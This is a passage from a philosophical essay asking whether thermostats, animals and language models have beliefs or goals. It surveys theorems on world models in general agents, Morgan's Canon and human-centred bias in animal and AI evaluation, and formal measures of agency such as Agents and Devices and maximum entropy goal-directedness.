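The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could just keep looking at it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to prove that this can't work for a machine with a wide enough range of abilities, because such a machine must have learned how its environment behaves. They did not accept Conant and Ashby's theorem as meaningful evidence of a model, because a regulator could satisfy it by taking the same action in every state.

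The term "world model" causes confusion because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Richens and colleagues used it to mean an estimate of the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate covers every combination of state, action and next state, and its error is limited.

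Their proof makes some strong assumptions about the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent can eventually reach any state from any other, the transition probabilities never change, and there are at least two actions. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice among several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

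The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing the ignition button on an unreliable furnace lights it 70 per cent of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the furnace lights at most k times in 50 presses, or it lights more than k times. The agent's first action must commit it to one of them. If k is 20, a good agent will choose "more than 20", and if k is 45, it will choose "at most 45". As we raise k, a perfect agent changes its choice at 35. Since 35 divided by 50 is 0.7, we can work out the furnace's reliability from the agent's choices alone.

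An imperfect agent may change its choice a little too early or too late, but the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Fifty presses make a goal of depth 101, because each press counts as two steps and the first action adds one. If the agent's failure rate is at most 10 per cent, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. This margin of error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it meets the standard for long enough goals.

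Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.17, for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, to 0.03, for agents with 10,000 steps of experience and goals of depth 600. The procedure worked this well even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. But the agents planned with a model they had learned, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that an agent built without one will acquire one.

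The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals are all immediate. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is perfect at every goal it can achieve with its first action, its choices place no limit on any of the probabilities. In a world where every action has the same effects, for example, any choice is as good as any other whatever the probabilities are, so an agent could be perfect without having learned them.

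The standard thermostat is close to this case. Its dial can give it different goals, but they are all of one simple sort, and at any moment it only has to turn the heat on, turn it off or leave it alone. It can keep a house comfortable without ever having to do one thing so that it can do another later, so the theorem gives us no reason to think that it contains a world model. The thermostat that starts the furnace at 5:52 does act for a later result, but it has only one such goal, and the proof requires far more.

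*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully see. Under the second extension, even an agent that can see nothing must encode the probabilities, because its goals concern the true state of the environment, and it can achieve them without knowing that it has. After its first action, it can move at random until it has made the required number of attempts. It only has to get right which of the two options is more likely. Cifuentes pointed out that the result would fail if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and that it might fail if the agent were penalized for being slow.

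Richens and colleagues located the information about the environment in the agent's policy, the rule that links its goals and experiences to its actions. They didn't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in their sense, much as Block's table of conversations contains a lot of information about what Aunt Bertha would say. Ramsey would still ask what the model does. A machine that follows the table finds the right line and takes the action listed there, but it never uses one part of the table to work out what would happen in the world.

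## The charge of human-centred bias, from animal minds to machine minds

The standard thermostat has failed most of the tests of belief in the earlier sections. Those who think it has beliefs could object that humans devised all these tests with humans in mind. Animal psychologists have argued about a similar objection for more than a century, and have been able to run experiments.

### Morgan's Canon

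In the late nineteenth century, students of animal behaviour credited animals with almost any mental capacity. According to an essay in Asterisk on animal and machine minds, George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, described scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that sought revenge after a failed hunt. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule to discourage this. Under Morgan's Canon, we should never explain what an animal does by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by one lower on the psychological scale.

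Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could let himself out of the garden by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch of the gate. Morgan had watched him learn to do it. Tony used to look out between the railings in various places, happened to lift the latch with his head, and only gradually came to do it without fumbling. Trial and error was enough to explain the trick, though a visitor who hadn't seen him learn it might have thought that he understood latches.

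Morgan's Canon ranks faculties as higher and lower, though people often summarize it as "prefer the simpler explanation". It can therefore count against a very simple explanation, such as "Tony understands latches". Curry adds in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that readers have often mistaken the Canon for a blanket condemnation of explaining animal behaviour by mental states. Twentieth-century behaviourists did condemn such explanations, for people as well as animals.

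The Canon gives odd results if we apply it to people. Habit is enough to explain why Anna stops at a red light, but nobody concludes that she has no beliefs about traffic lights. If we apply the Canon only to animals, we will find fewer mental abilities in them than in ourselves, whatever they are like. The Canon may be a sensible default before we have evidence, but it can't show that an animal lacks an ability. *Morgan's canon is not evidence* questions whether the Canon is a suitable foundation for theories of traits that only humans are supposed to have.

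### Denying too much, and expecting too much

In the late 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism, which is refusing in advance to accept that humans and animals share a trait. Someone who says that a tickled child laughs but a tickled ape only produces "vocalized panting" may be making this mistake.

De Waal thought evolution gave us a reason to risk anthropomorphism with our close relatives. Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor only several million years ago. If both species do the same thing in the same circumstances, the simplest assumption is that the mental causes are similar too. Otherwise, evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways in a short time.

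This argument can't support attributing beliefs to a thermostat, which shares no ancestor with us. It gives little support for attributing them to chatbots either. Chatbots write sentences like ours because engineers trained them on human writing, so the resemblance doesn't show that their sentences and ours have similar causes.

Some animals have also failed tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. As Asterisk recounts, gibbons seemed unable to use tools when experimenters laid them on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are good for swinging but bad for picking things up off a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons readily used them. Elephants at first failed to recognize themselves in mirrors because the mirrors were too small.

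Cameron Buckner noticed another problem, this one with the human side of the comparison. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), he coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals against an exaggerated idea of what people typically do. His main case was the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know.

In an experiment from 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room containing two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece. Sceptics replied that it might know nothing about seeing and might have learned only that going for food is risky when a dominant animal is facing the food with nothing in between. They said that to show it understood seeing, the chimpanzee would have to think of seeing as a hidden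 mental state, beyond any such cue.

Buckner complained that we rarely ask whether people meet this standard. When you judge whether a waiter has seen you wave, you too go by where his eyes are pointing and whether a pillar is in the way. You could reflect on his hidden mental state, but you usually don't. Buckner recommended David Hume's rule that if humans and animals do the same thing, we should explain it in the same way. The rule means that the sceptics should test people with the same task and score them in the same way, though it doesn't prove that the chimpanzee understands seeing.

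AI researchers have made the same mistake. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the machine's performance closely but rarely examine the human performance they compare it with. In 2023, for example, a group of linguists asked several language models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical and concluded that the models couldn't tell. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) looked again at the human answers. On sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The key the man the dog bit lost was mine", people were right only 47.1 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The linguists had also marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences as ungrammatical, though 43 per cent of the participants accepted them. When Hu and her colleagues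 asked the models exactly the same question as the people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, scored higher than the people.

### Deciding flies and remembering plants

Some philosophers and biologists think we should stop using humans as the standard for psychological words. Carrie Figdor, in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), argued that when biologists say that fruit flies decide or that neurons prefer certain stimuli, they mean it literally. On her view, scientists find out what deciding is partly by extending their models of it to new cases, so the human case doesn't permanently fix the word's meaning.

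One of her examples is a model of decisions that psychologists built for people. Suppose that Anna has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In the model, noisy evidence adds up in her head until the total reaches one of two limits, each at distance a from the starting point, and then she answers. If v is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, and s measures the noise, then

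chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−2av/s²)),

average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²).

If a and s are both 1, an easy choice (v = 2) takes Anna 0.48 units of time on average, and she gets it right 98 per cent of the time. A hard choice (v = 0.5) takes her 0.92 units on average, and she gets it right 73 per cent of the time. In 2014 biologists reported that fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour also take longer and make more mistakes when the strengths are close, and that a model of this kind fits their behaviour.

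This is good evidence that flies do something importantly like human deciding. But equations alone can't show this, since a speck of dust drifting and jiggling in a stream until it touches one bank or the other may obey the same equations without deciding anything. The fly's case is different because the total in the model stands for evidence, which the fly uses to choose where to go. The standard thermostat also has two limits, at 19 and 21 °C, but what drifts between them is the room's temperature, not a running total of evidence about it.

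Other researchers have looked for cognition in still simpler organisms, and Pamela Lyon argues that bacteria have it. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. Chemical marks on its receptors store a trace of how much food was around a few seconds ago. If there is more food now, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it tends to move toward the food. Plants can store information too. A Venus flytrap usually stays open when an insect touches one of its hairs, but snaps shut if a second touch follows within about 20 seconds. Like the standard thermostat, it responds to the same stimulus in different ways depending on what happened earlier.

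The biologist Michael Levin ranks systems by how we can get them to change what they do. We have to alter a clock's parts, but we need only reset a thermostat's goal. We can train a dog with rewards and give a person reasons. Levin thinks some living tissue also has goals that we can reset. If experimenters briefly block the electrical connections between cells in a piece of flatworm, it can grow into a worm with a head at each end. If they later cut that worm up in plain water, the pieces also grow two heads, even though the worm's genes haven't changed. Levin describes this as rewriting the body plan that the cells aim at.

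His scale describes a real difference between a thermostat and a clock. But it also puts thermostats well below dogs, and someone can accept the whole scale without thinking that anything near the bottom has beliefs.

### Whether cognition needs a mark

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks this widening has gone too far. He and Kenneth Aizawa argued that cognition needs a "mark", a property that distinguishes cognitive processes from all others. Part of that mark, they argued, is having states whose content doesn't derive from anybody's use of them. Adams later objected to claims that bacteria and plants have cognition, arguing that responding to information, even very usefully, isn't enough.

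He worries that a word that applies to everything explains nothing. If "remembers" means only that an earlier event left a trace that affects what happens later, then the flytrap remembers the first touch, the thermostat remembers that the room was cold, and a car door that sticks because a lamp post dented it remembers the lamp post. Saying that the door remembers the lamp post adds nothing to the explanation that it sticks because of the dent.

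Lyon can fairly reply that the bacterium's trace is there because it helps the bacterium find food, whereas the dent does nothing for the car. But this reply puts a condition on cognition, and so concedes that some mark of cognition is needed. Adams also has a problem, because on theories like Millikan's, which base content on biological function, bacteria have states whose content nobody gave them. He therefore needs more than underived content to exclude them.

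Defining "cognition" would not settle which things have minds, though both sides sometimes write as though it would. A fly might make decisions, and a Venus flytrap might remember, without believing anything. McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and people who want to widen mental categories to include simple organisms would benefit from doing the same.

### Two ways to underestimate a language model

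In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extended the charge of human-centred bias to the way researchers test language models. They distinguished performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who panics may perform badly despite having it. Researchers allow for both possibilities when they test people, but Millière and Rathkopf thought that researchers worry almost entirely about success without competence when they test language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens the neglected error, overlooking competence when performance is poor, to de Waal's anthropodenial.

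The first bias they described is auxiliary oversight, which means always taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing, when the failure may have another cause. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. An experimenter can test whether a model distinguishes "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs" by asking it which is more correct, or by checking which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Models usually scored better on the second method. Some did no better than guessing when asked outright, which suggests that they had trouble with the question rather than the grammar. The gap generally shrank as models got bigger, much as children get better at handling an experimenter's instructions as they grow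 older.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows a limit of the easier method. Across 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, probability separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones poorly unless the two formed a matched pair, since a model's probabilities also depend on a sentence's content. Removing an unfair demand therefore doesn't improve a test if the new version measures something other than grammatical knowledge.

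A harder case concerns analogies. One puzzle gives the solver an alphabet in scrambled order, in which the letters k w b f z t appear consecutively, and so do q a h v g m. If [q a h v] changes to [q a h m], what should [k w b f] change to? The last letter moves two places along, so the answer is [k w b t]. GPT-4 did much worse than people on such puzzles, and critics concluded that it couldn't really reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, suspected that it failed because it couldn't count along the list. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run small programs, which it used to find the positions of letters. Judging by their tables of errors, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles involving one step and 30 of 60 involving two, which was statistically indistinguishable from the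 human results.

However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of counting. Webb and his colleagues told the version without programs to give only the answer, while the version with programs usually reasoned at length first. Either the programs or the longer reasoning could have helped. There is also evidence that the strange alphabet isn't wholly to blame. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT models can usually name the letter before or after a given one in a scrambled alphabet. Solving a puzzle requires more than that, so the question remains open for those models. OpenAI has long since replaced them, but tests of their successors face the same problem of method.

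If we claim that an obstacle hides an ability, we need evidence that the ability appears when we remove the obstacle. The thermostat's defenders might say that it has beliefs but can't show them, because it has no voice and only one wire to the furnace. But if we connect it to a loudspeaker that announces "It's cold in here" whenever the switch closes, we learn nothing new about what it can do. We also know everything that goes on inside it, so it can't have a hidden ability.

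Millière and Rathkopf called the second bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model that solves a problem differently from a human hasn't really solved it. They gave addition as an example. Kantamneni and Tegmark have since worked out how three models add, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

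The models represent a number partly as a point on a line and partly as the positions of the hands on four clocks, which return to the start every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. Together, the line and the clocks form a kind of spiral. To add 38 and 45, a model in effect starts with the hands at 38 and turns each one forward 45 steps. The 10-step clock goes from 8 to 3, the last digit of the answer, and the 100-step clock goes from 38 to 83.

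To check that GPT-J really uses the spiral, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with one number changed, then put back the internal state that belonged to the original number. Restoring the whole state raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, on the scale the model uses to rank possible answers. Restoring only the part that fits the spiral raised it by 7.21, but restoring the best fit to an ordinary polynomial raised it by only 3.09. The method is strange, but it explains most of what the model does when it adds. (Kantamneni and Tegmark mention another group's claim that models add by a collection of rules of thumb instead.)

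The fact that no child adds this way is no reason to deny that a model can add. Millière and Rathkopf said that what matters is whether a method is general, and they agreed with Block that looking up stored answers isn't enough. By their standard, though, GPT-J is only a moderately good adder. It gets a fifth of these sums wrong, and the way it represents numbers changes abruptly at 100, whereas the method children learn at school works for numbers of any length. We can criticize the model for this without requiring it to add as a child does.

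They also considered the objection that we have to measure models against humans, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They agreed that we have to start with humans, but said human abilities should serve as a template for the search, not as a list of requirements. The search might even lead to new categories of mind that fit machines better than our existing ones do, and philosophers have since proposed some for chatbots.

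One step in their argument assumes that Searle was wrong instead of showing it. They said we should set aside what a system is made of from the start, because otherwise it would be impossible by definition for a silicon machine to share any human ability. But Searle had left it as an empirical question which things besides brains have the right causal powers.

### What people say about machines

The opposite charge is that we attribute minds too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare our reaction to chatbots with seeing faces in clouds, and call it "linguistic pareidolia". Nearly every fluent sentence we have met came from a person, so we sense a person behind a chatbot's sentences too, even when we know there isn't one. Users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and sympathy.

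Psychologists who ask people directly, however, get fairly cautious answers. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 American adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 from 0 to 100 on "agency" (planning and self-control) and "experience" (pleasure and pain).

| | Average rating for agency | Average rating for experience |
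|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 93.72 | 96.93 |
| AI system with the highest rating | 39.42 (Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy) | 16.87 (Jennie, a robot puppy) |
| AI system with the lowest rating | 21.85 (Jennie) | 4.86 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) |
| Object with the lowest rating | 4.01 (rock) | 3.64 (plate) |

Participants thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They ranked the robot puppy last among the AI systems for agency but first for experience, so they didn't treat "having a mind" as a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. But their answers may partly reflect what Ladak and colleagues told them. Participants read that Cicero could negotiate, cooperate and deceive, and anyone who believed this would give it some credit for planning.

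Such answers are also easy to shift. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) based three short videos about language models on Dennett's three stances. One explained the mechanism, one presented the models as tools, and one presented them as companions with intentions. They divided 470 people into four groups, each of which watched one video or none. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.76 for people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 for the rest. The effect isn't large, but it came from less than five minutes of video that revealed no new ability. The other two videos didn't noticeably change the ratings.

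Chen and colleagues grouped the 40 capacities by which ratings went together. "Knowing things" and "remembering things" fell into a cognitive group, which averaged 4.60. "Holding beliefs" fell into another group, along with free will and self-awareness, which averaged only 1.75. This is odd, because most philosophers think that you can't know something without believing it. The participants probably took "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions, such as religious beliefs. If so, we can't tell from their answers whether they thought a language model could take something to be the case.

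A survey can show that people's first impressions of a thing depend on how it looks, how it talks and whether others recommend it, but it can't settle whether machines have beliefs. The influence of these factors is a reason not to rely on first impressions when deciding whether a thermostat has beliefs.

People can also make both errors at once. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, criticize researchers for assuming that language models should reason in ordinary language and take tests designed for people. Someone who assumes that a model resembles us will overestimate its abilities when it passes a law exam and underestimate them when it can't count letters.

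### When a condition is parochial

We first based all our conditions for belief on human beings, because we learned the word by talking about each other. That origin doesn't make the conditions unjustified, just as the foot is still a good unit for measuring tables although it was originally the length of a human foot.

In other cases a human limit does distort a concept. People once thought of light as what we can see. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and found that a thermometer warmed up when placed just beyond the red end, where nothing was visible. The invisible rays turned out to reflect and bend as light does. Requiring light to be visible to us had been parochial, because the same laws held for rays we couldn't see.

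We can test a condition of belief in the same way, by finding something that fails it and asking whether the rest of what we know about belief still applies. A belief can be false, changes in response to evidence, and helps its owner with whatever she is doing. If all this holds without the condition, the condition is parochial. We should also check whether humans meet it. If many don't, and we still credit them with beliefs, we are making the mistake Buckner described.

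This list of what we know about belief also comes from the human case, but anyone who objects to it for that reason has to say what would be left of belief without it. If a state can't be false, doesn't respond to evidence and has only one function, we learn nothing about it by calling it a belief.

Requiring language for all belief looks parochial. Some adults who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. Davidson, who held that only creatures with language can have thoughts, could answer that these people once had language. But he couldn't say the same of infants, who seem to keep track of hidden toys, or of chimpanzees, who take account of what a rival can see. Some beliefs probably do require language, such as the belief that tax returns are due in April.

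It is harder to judge whether requiring beliefs to be conscious is parochial. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet can often guess correctly what is there. They seldom use this information unless asked to guess. This might show that information must be conscious to work as a belief, or only that a belief must be available for many purposes and that such information is usually conscious in humans. To decide, we would need a creature known to be unconscious whose states were still available for many purposes. There is no agreed example, partly because we have no agreed test for consciousness. So we can't yet say that the requirement is parochial, and we can't confidently use it to exclude a machine.

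The requirement of general inference is much easier to defend against the charge of human-centred bias. This requirement, which Stich defended, is that a belief can combine with many others to produce new conclusions. If we drop it, most of what we know about belief no longer applies. The thermostat's switch can't combine with anything, so it can only run the furnace, and no further evidence can correct it when a candle is warming the strip. The bacterium's chemical trace is similarly limited, since it only affects how often the bacterium tumbles. The requirement also excludes some of our own states, so it doesn't simply favour human beings.

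The requirement that beliefs combine with one another would be parochial if we set it too high, since people often fail to put two of their own beliefs together. A fair version would require only that a state can combine with some others and serve more than one purpose. Dennett's improved thermostat, which hears complaints and shops around for fuel, would largely meet that requirement without being much like a person.

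## Mathematical tests for ascribing goals and beliefs, 2018–2025

Dennett never said how much better the intentional stance must predict a thing's behaviour than rival stances do before the thing counts as a believer. Since 2018 several research groups, most with members at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. A formula treats a thermostat, a mouse and a person alike, which should appeal to anyone worried about human-centred tests. But most of these formulas measure goals rather than beliefs, and people still have to choose the inputs.

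### A device or an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) considers an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs. She can describe the system as a device, using a rule for which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, using a goal and the assumption that the system does whatever best achieves it, apart from occasional mistakes. Each description assigns a probability to the behaviour she has seen.

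She considers many rules and many goals, and gives simpler ones more weight. In the theoretical version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. Let M_d be the weighted total of the probabilities that the device descriptions give to the behaviour, and M_g the total for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

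probability of an agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here is how this might go for the standard thermostat, with invented lengths and only two candidate descriptions:

| Description | Assumed length | Probability it gives to the behaviour | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device: "on below 19 °C, off above 21 °C, otherwise no change" | 20 bits | 1 | 8/9 |
| Agent: "keep the room between 19 and 21 °C with as few switchings as possible" | 23 bits | 1 | 1/9 |

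The agent description's predictions are always correct, but the device description ranks higher because it is three bits shorter. Longer observation won't change the ranking, because both descriptions will keep predicting correctly. Orseau and colleagues' claim that evidence quickly outweighs any bias in the starting weights holds only for descriptions that make different predictions. A language with a short word for "keep between" could reverse the result.

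A cruder goal, "keep the room as near 20 °C as possible", might take only 15 bits to describe, but it mispredicts the furnace for 48 of the 93 minutes in each cycle. Even if we allow for slips, it predicts no better than a coin toss, so its probability halves almost every minute. After one cycle, this penalty is about 93 bits, compared with the 5 bits saved by the shorter description.

Orseau and colleagues didn't do this calculation, but they put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. They contrasted it with a neural network that plays Go well by reacting to each position without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, while describing its goal takes only a few words, "it wants to win". A system that only reacts can therefore still count as an agent on this test, which doesn't measure what happens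 inside the system.

The test also ignores the computation the agent description needs to work out the best action. Orseau and colleagues saw that, in a version that penalizes slow computation, this might make everything look like an agent, and they suggested counting the length of the goal twice. If we did that in the table, the thermostat's chance of being an agent would fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 67 million. It is hard to regard a number that changes so much with how we count the goal's length as a fact about the thermostat.

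The method works better when the agent and device descriptions predict different behaviour. Orseau and colleagues tested it on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because it was unlikely to have got there by accident.

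One triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the test classified it as a device. We might say that it wanted to avoid walls, but the observer's list of possible goals contained only the four balloons. Another triangle moved at random, and the test gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, because the only options were agent and device.

### Rewiring the thermostat

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but by accident. They also noted that if a system makes only a yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already too short to compress.

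"Discovering Agents" (2022) proposed that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example of something that passes is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it aims left, with probability 0.3. If the ice instead makes the mouse slip three times in four, aiming left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn this after enough trials. To find agents in general, an experimenter changes standing conditions such as the slipperiness of the ice, gives the system a chance to learn about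 the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing also changes.

Kenton and colleagues applied this to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. Suppose the standard thermostat's furnace becomes a cooler of the same strength. When the room falls to 19 °C, the thermostat turns the cooler on. The room then gets colder and never reaches 21 °C, so the thermostat never turns the cooler off. The room falls below freezing in about three hours, according to the equation we used for the 93-minute cycle with +6 changed to −6.

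A designer who knew about the cooler would have connected the strip differently. Kenton and colleagues concluded that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but that a thermostat together with the process that created it is. They said the same of most programs trained with rewards (reinforcement learning). Training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but once training stops, the policy is fixed.

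This is close to Dretske's view that the electrician's work explains why the thermostat turns on the furnace rather than the garage door. It also treats Dretske's moth like the thermostat. If diving started to bring moths closer to bats, natural selection might change the species, but a moth acting purely on instinct would keep diving.

We could build a thermostat that passes the test by adding one bit of memory and a rule that reverses its switch if the room gets colder for an hour while the machine is on. The bit would play the role of a belief missing from McCarthy's list, that turning on the furnace will warm the room. It could be wrong, and experience would correct it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, requires an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and finds no such model in an ordinary thermostat beyond what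 is implicit in its design. The improved thermostat has a tiny model of this kind. But the new bit serves only one purpose and combines with nothing except the switch, so it is a poor candidate for a belief.

This thermostat changes its policy if "policy" means the way its switch currently works, but not if it means the whole rule, including the part about reversing. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that many systems are like this, and that whether they count as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we choose to call adaptation.

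### How much a goal helps us predict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives systems a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, we need to know what pursuing a goal predicts, which is difficult because mice and people pursue their goals imperfectly. For each level of success that a system could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. Of these policies, they use the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

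MEG = max over π′ of the average of Σ [log π′(d | o) − log(1/k)].

Here d is a choice, o is what the system observes before making it, and k is the number of options. The policy π′ is one of the maximally random policies, and π′(d | o) is the probability it gives to d when the system observes o. The sum covers all the system's choices, and the average is over its actual behavior.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, equally often, and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

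A score of zero means the goal doesn't help us predict the system. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and so does any system scored on a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always turns left also scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, even though we can predict it perfectly, but it scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left.

The standard thermostat's score for the goal of moving the room toward 20 °C depends on which of its choices we count. If we count only the moments when the room reaches a temperature limit, the thermostat chooses correctly every time and scores 0.69 per choice. If we count every minute of the cycle as a separate choice, it chooses correctly 45 times out of 93 and scores about 0.0005.

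The rewired thermostat also scores 0.69 per choice. Below 19 °C, it always takes the worse of its two options, since the room would cool more slowly with the machine off. A system that reliably does the worst thing is as predictable from the goal as one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues noticed this and said that such systems could be given a negative score, but they left the sign out for simplicity. As a result, the measure can't distinguish a thermostat that warms a cold house from one that cools it further.

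They tested the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid to a target without falling off a cliff. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the agents still behaved optimally, because easier success is weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, we would learn little about a thermostat's goals from seeing it keep a room between −20 and 50 °C.

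When MacDermott and colleagues had the program search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest part of the target, so they looked as if they wanted only that part. Such a search needs limits, because anything that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommended measuring goals by their effects on the world, and said there would be little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

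### Ascribing beliefs as well

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ascribed beliefs and goals together. An observer imagines a world, which needn't be like the real one, and specifies what the system would sense there after each thing it might do and what would count as success. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that world, the observer may say that it believes it is in that world and wants that success.

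For the standard thermostat, she could imagine a world where "on" warms the room and the thermostat succeeds on the last day of winter if the room has stayed between 19 and 21 °C. If someone then rewires the furnace, she can naturally say that the thermostat still wants the same thing but now falsely believes that "on" warms the room.

Unfortunately, almost everything can be described in a similar way. McGregor and colleagues proved that any behaviour without randomness is the only optimal behaviour in some imaginary world, namely one where any departure from it ruins the chance of success for ever. We can therefore describe the thermostat as believing that it will lose all chance of success unless it switches at 19 and 21 °C, and Dennett's lectern as believing the same about standing still.

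McGregor and colleagues called this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", since it means that we can't recognize agents by any special kind of behaviour. They admitted that they can't yet use their framework to tell which ascriptions are better than others, which was the point of Dennett's test. The later theorem that we can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs has the same gap. Orseau and colleagues' weights help a little. To state the goal "follow this rule or lose everything", we have to state the rule, so the description will normally be longer than the rule alone, and the weights will favour treating the system as a device.

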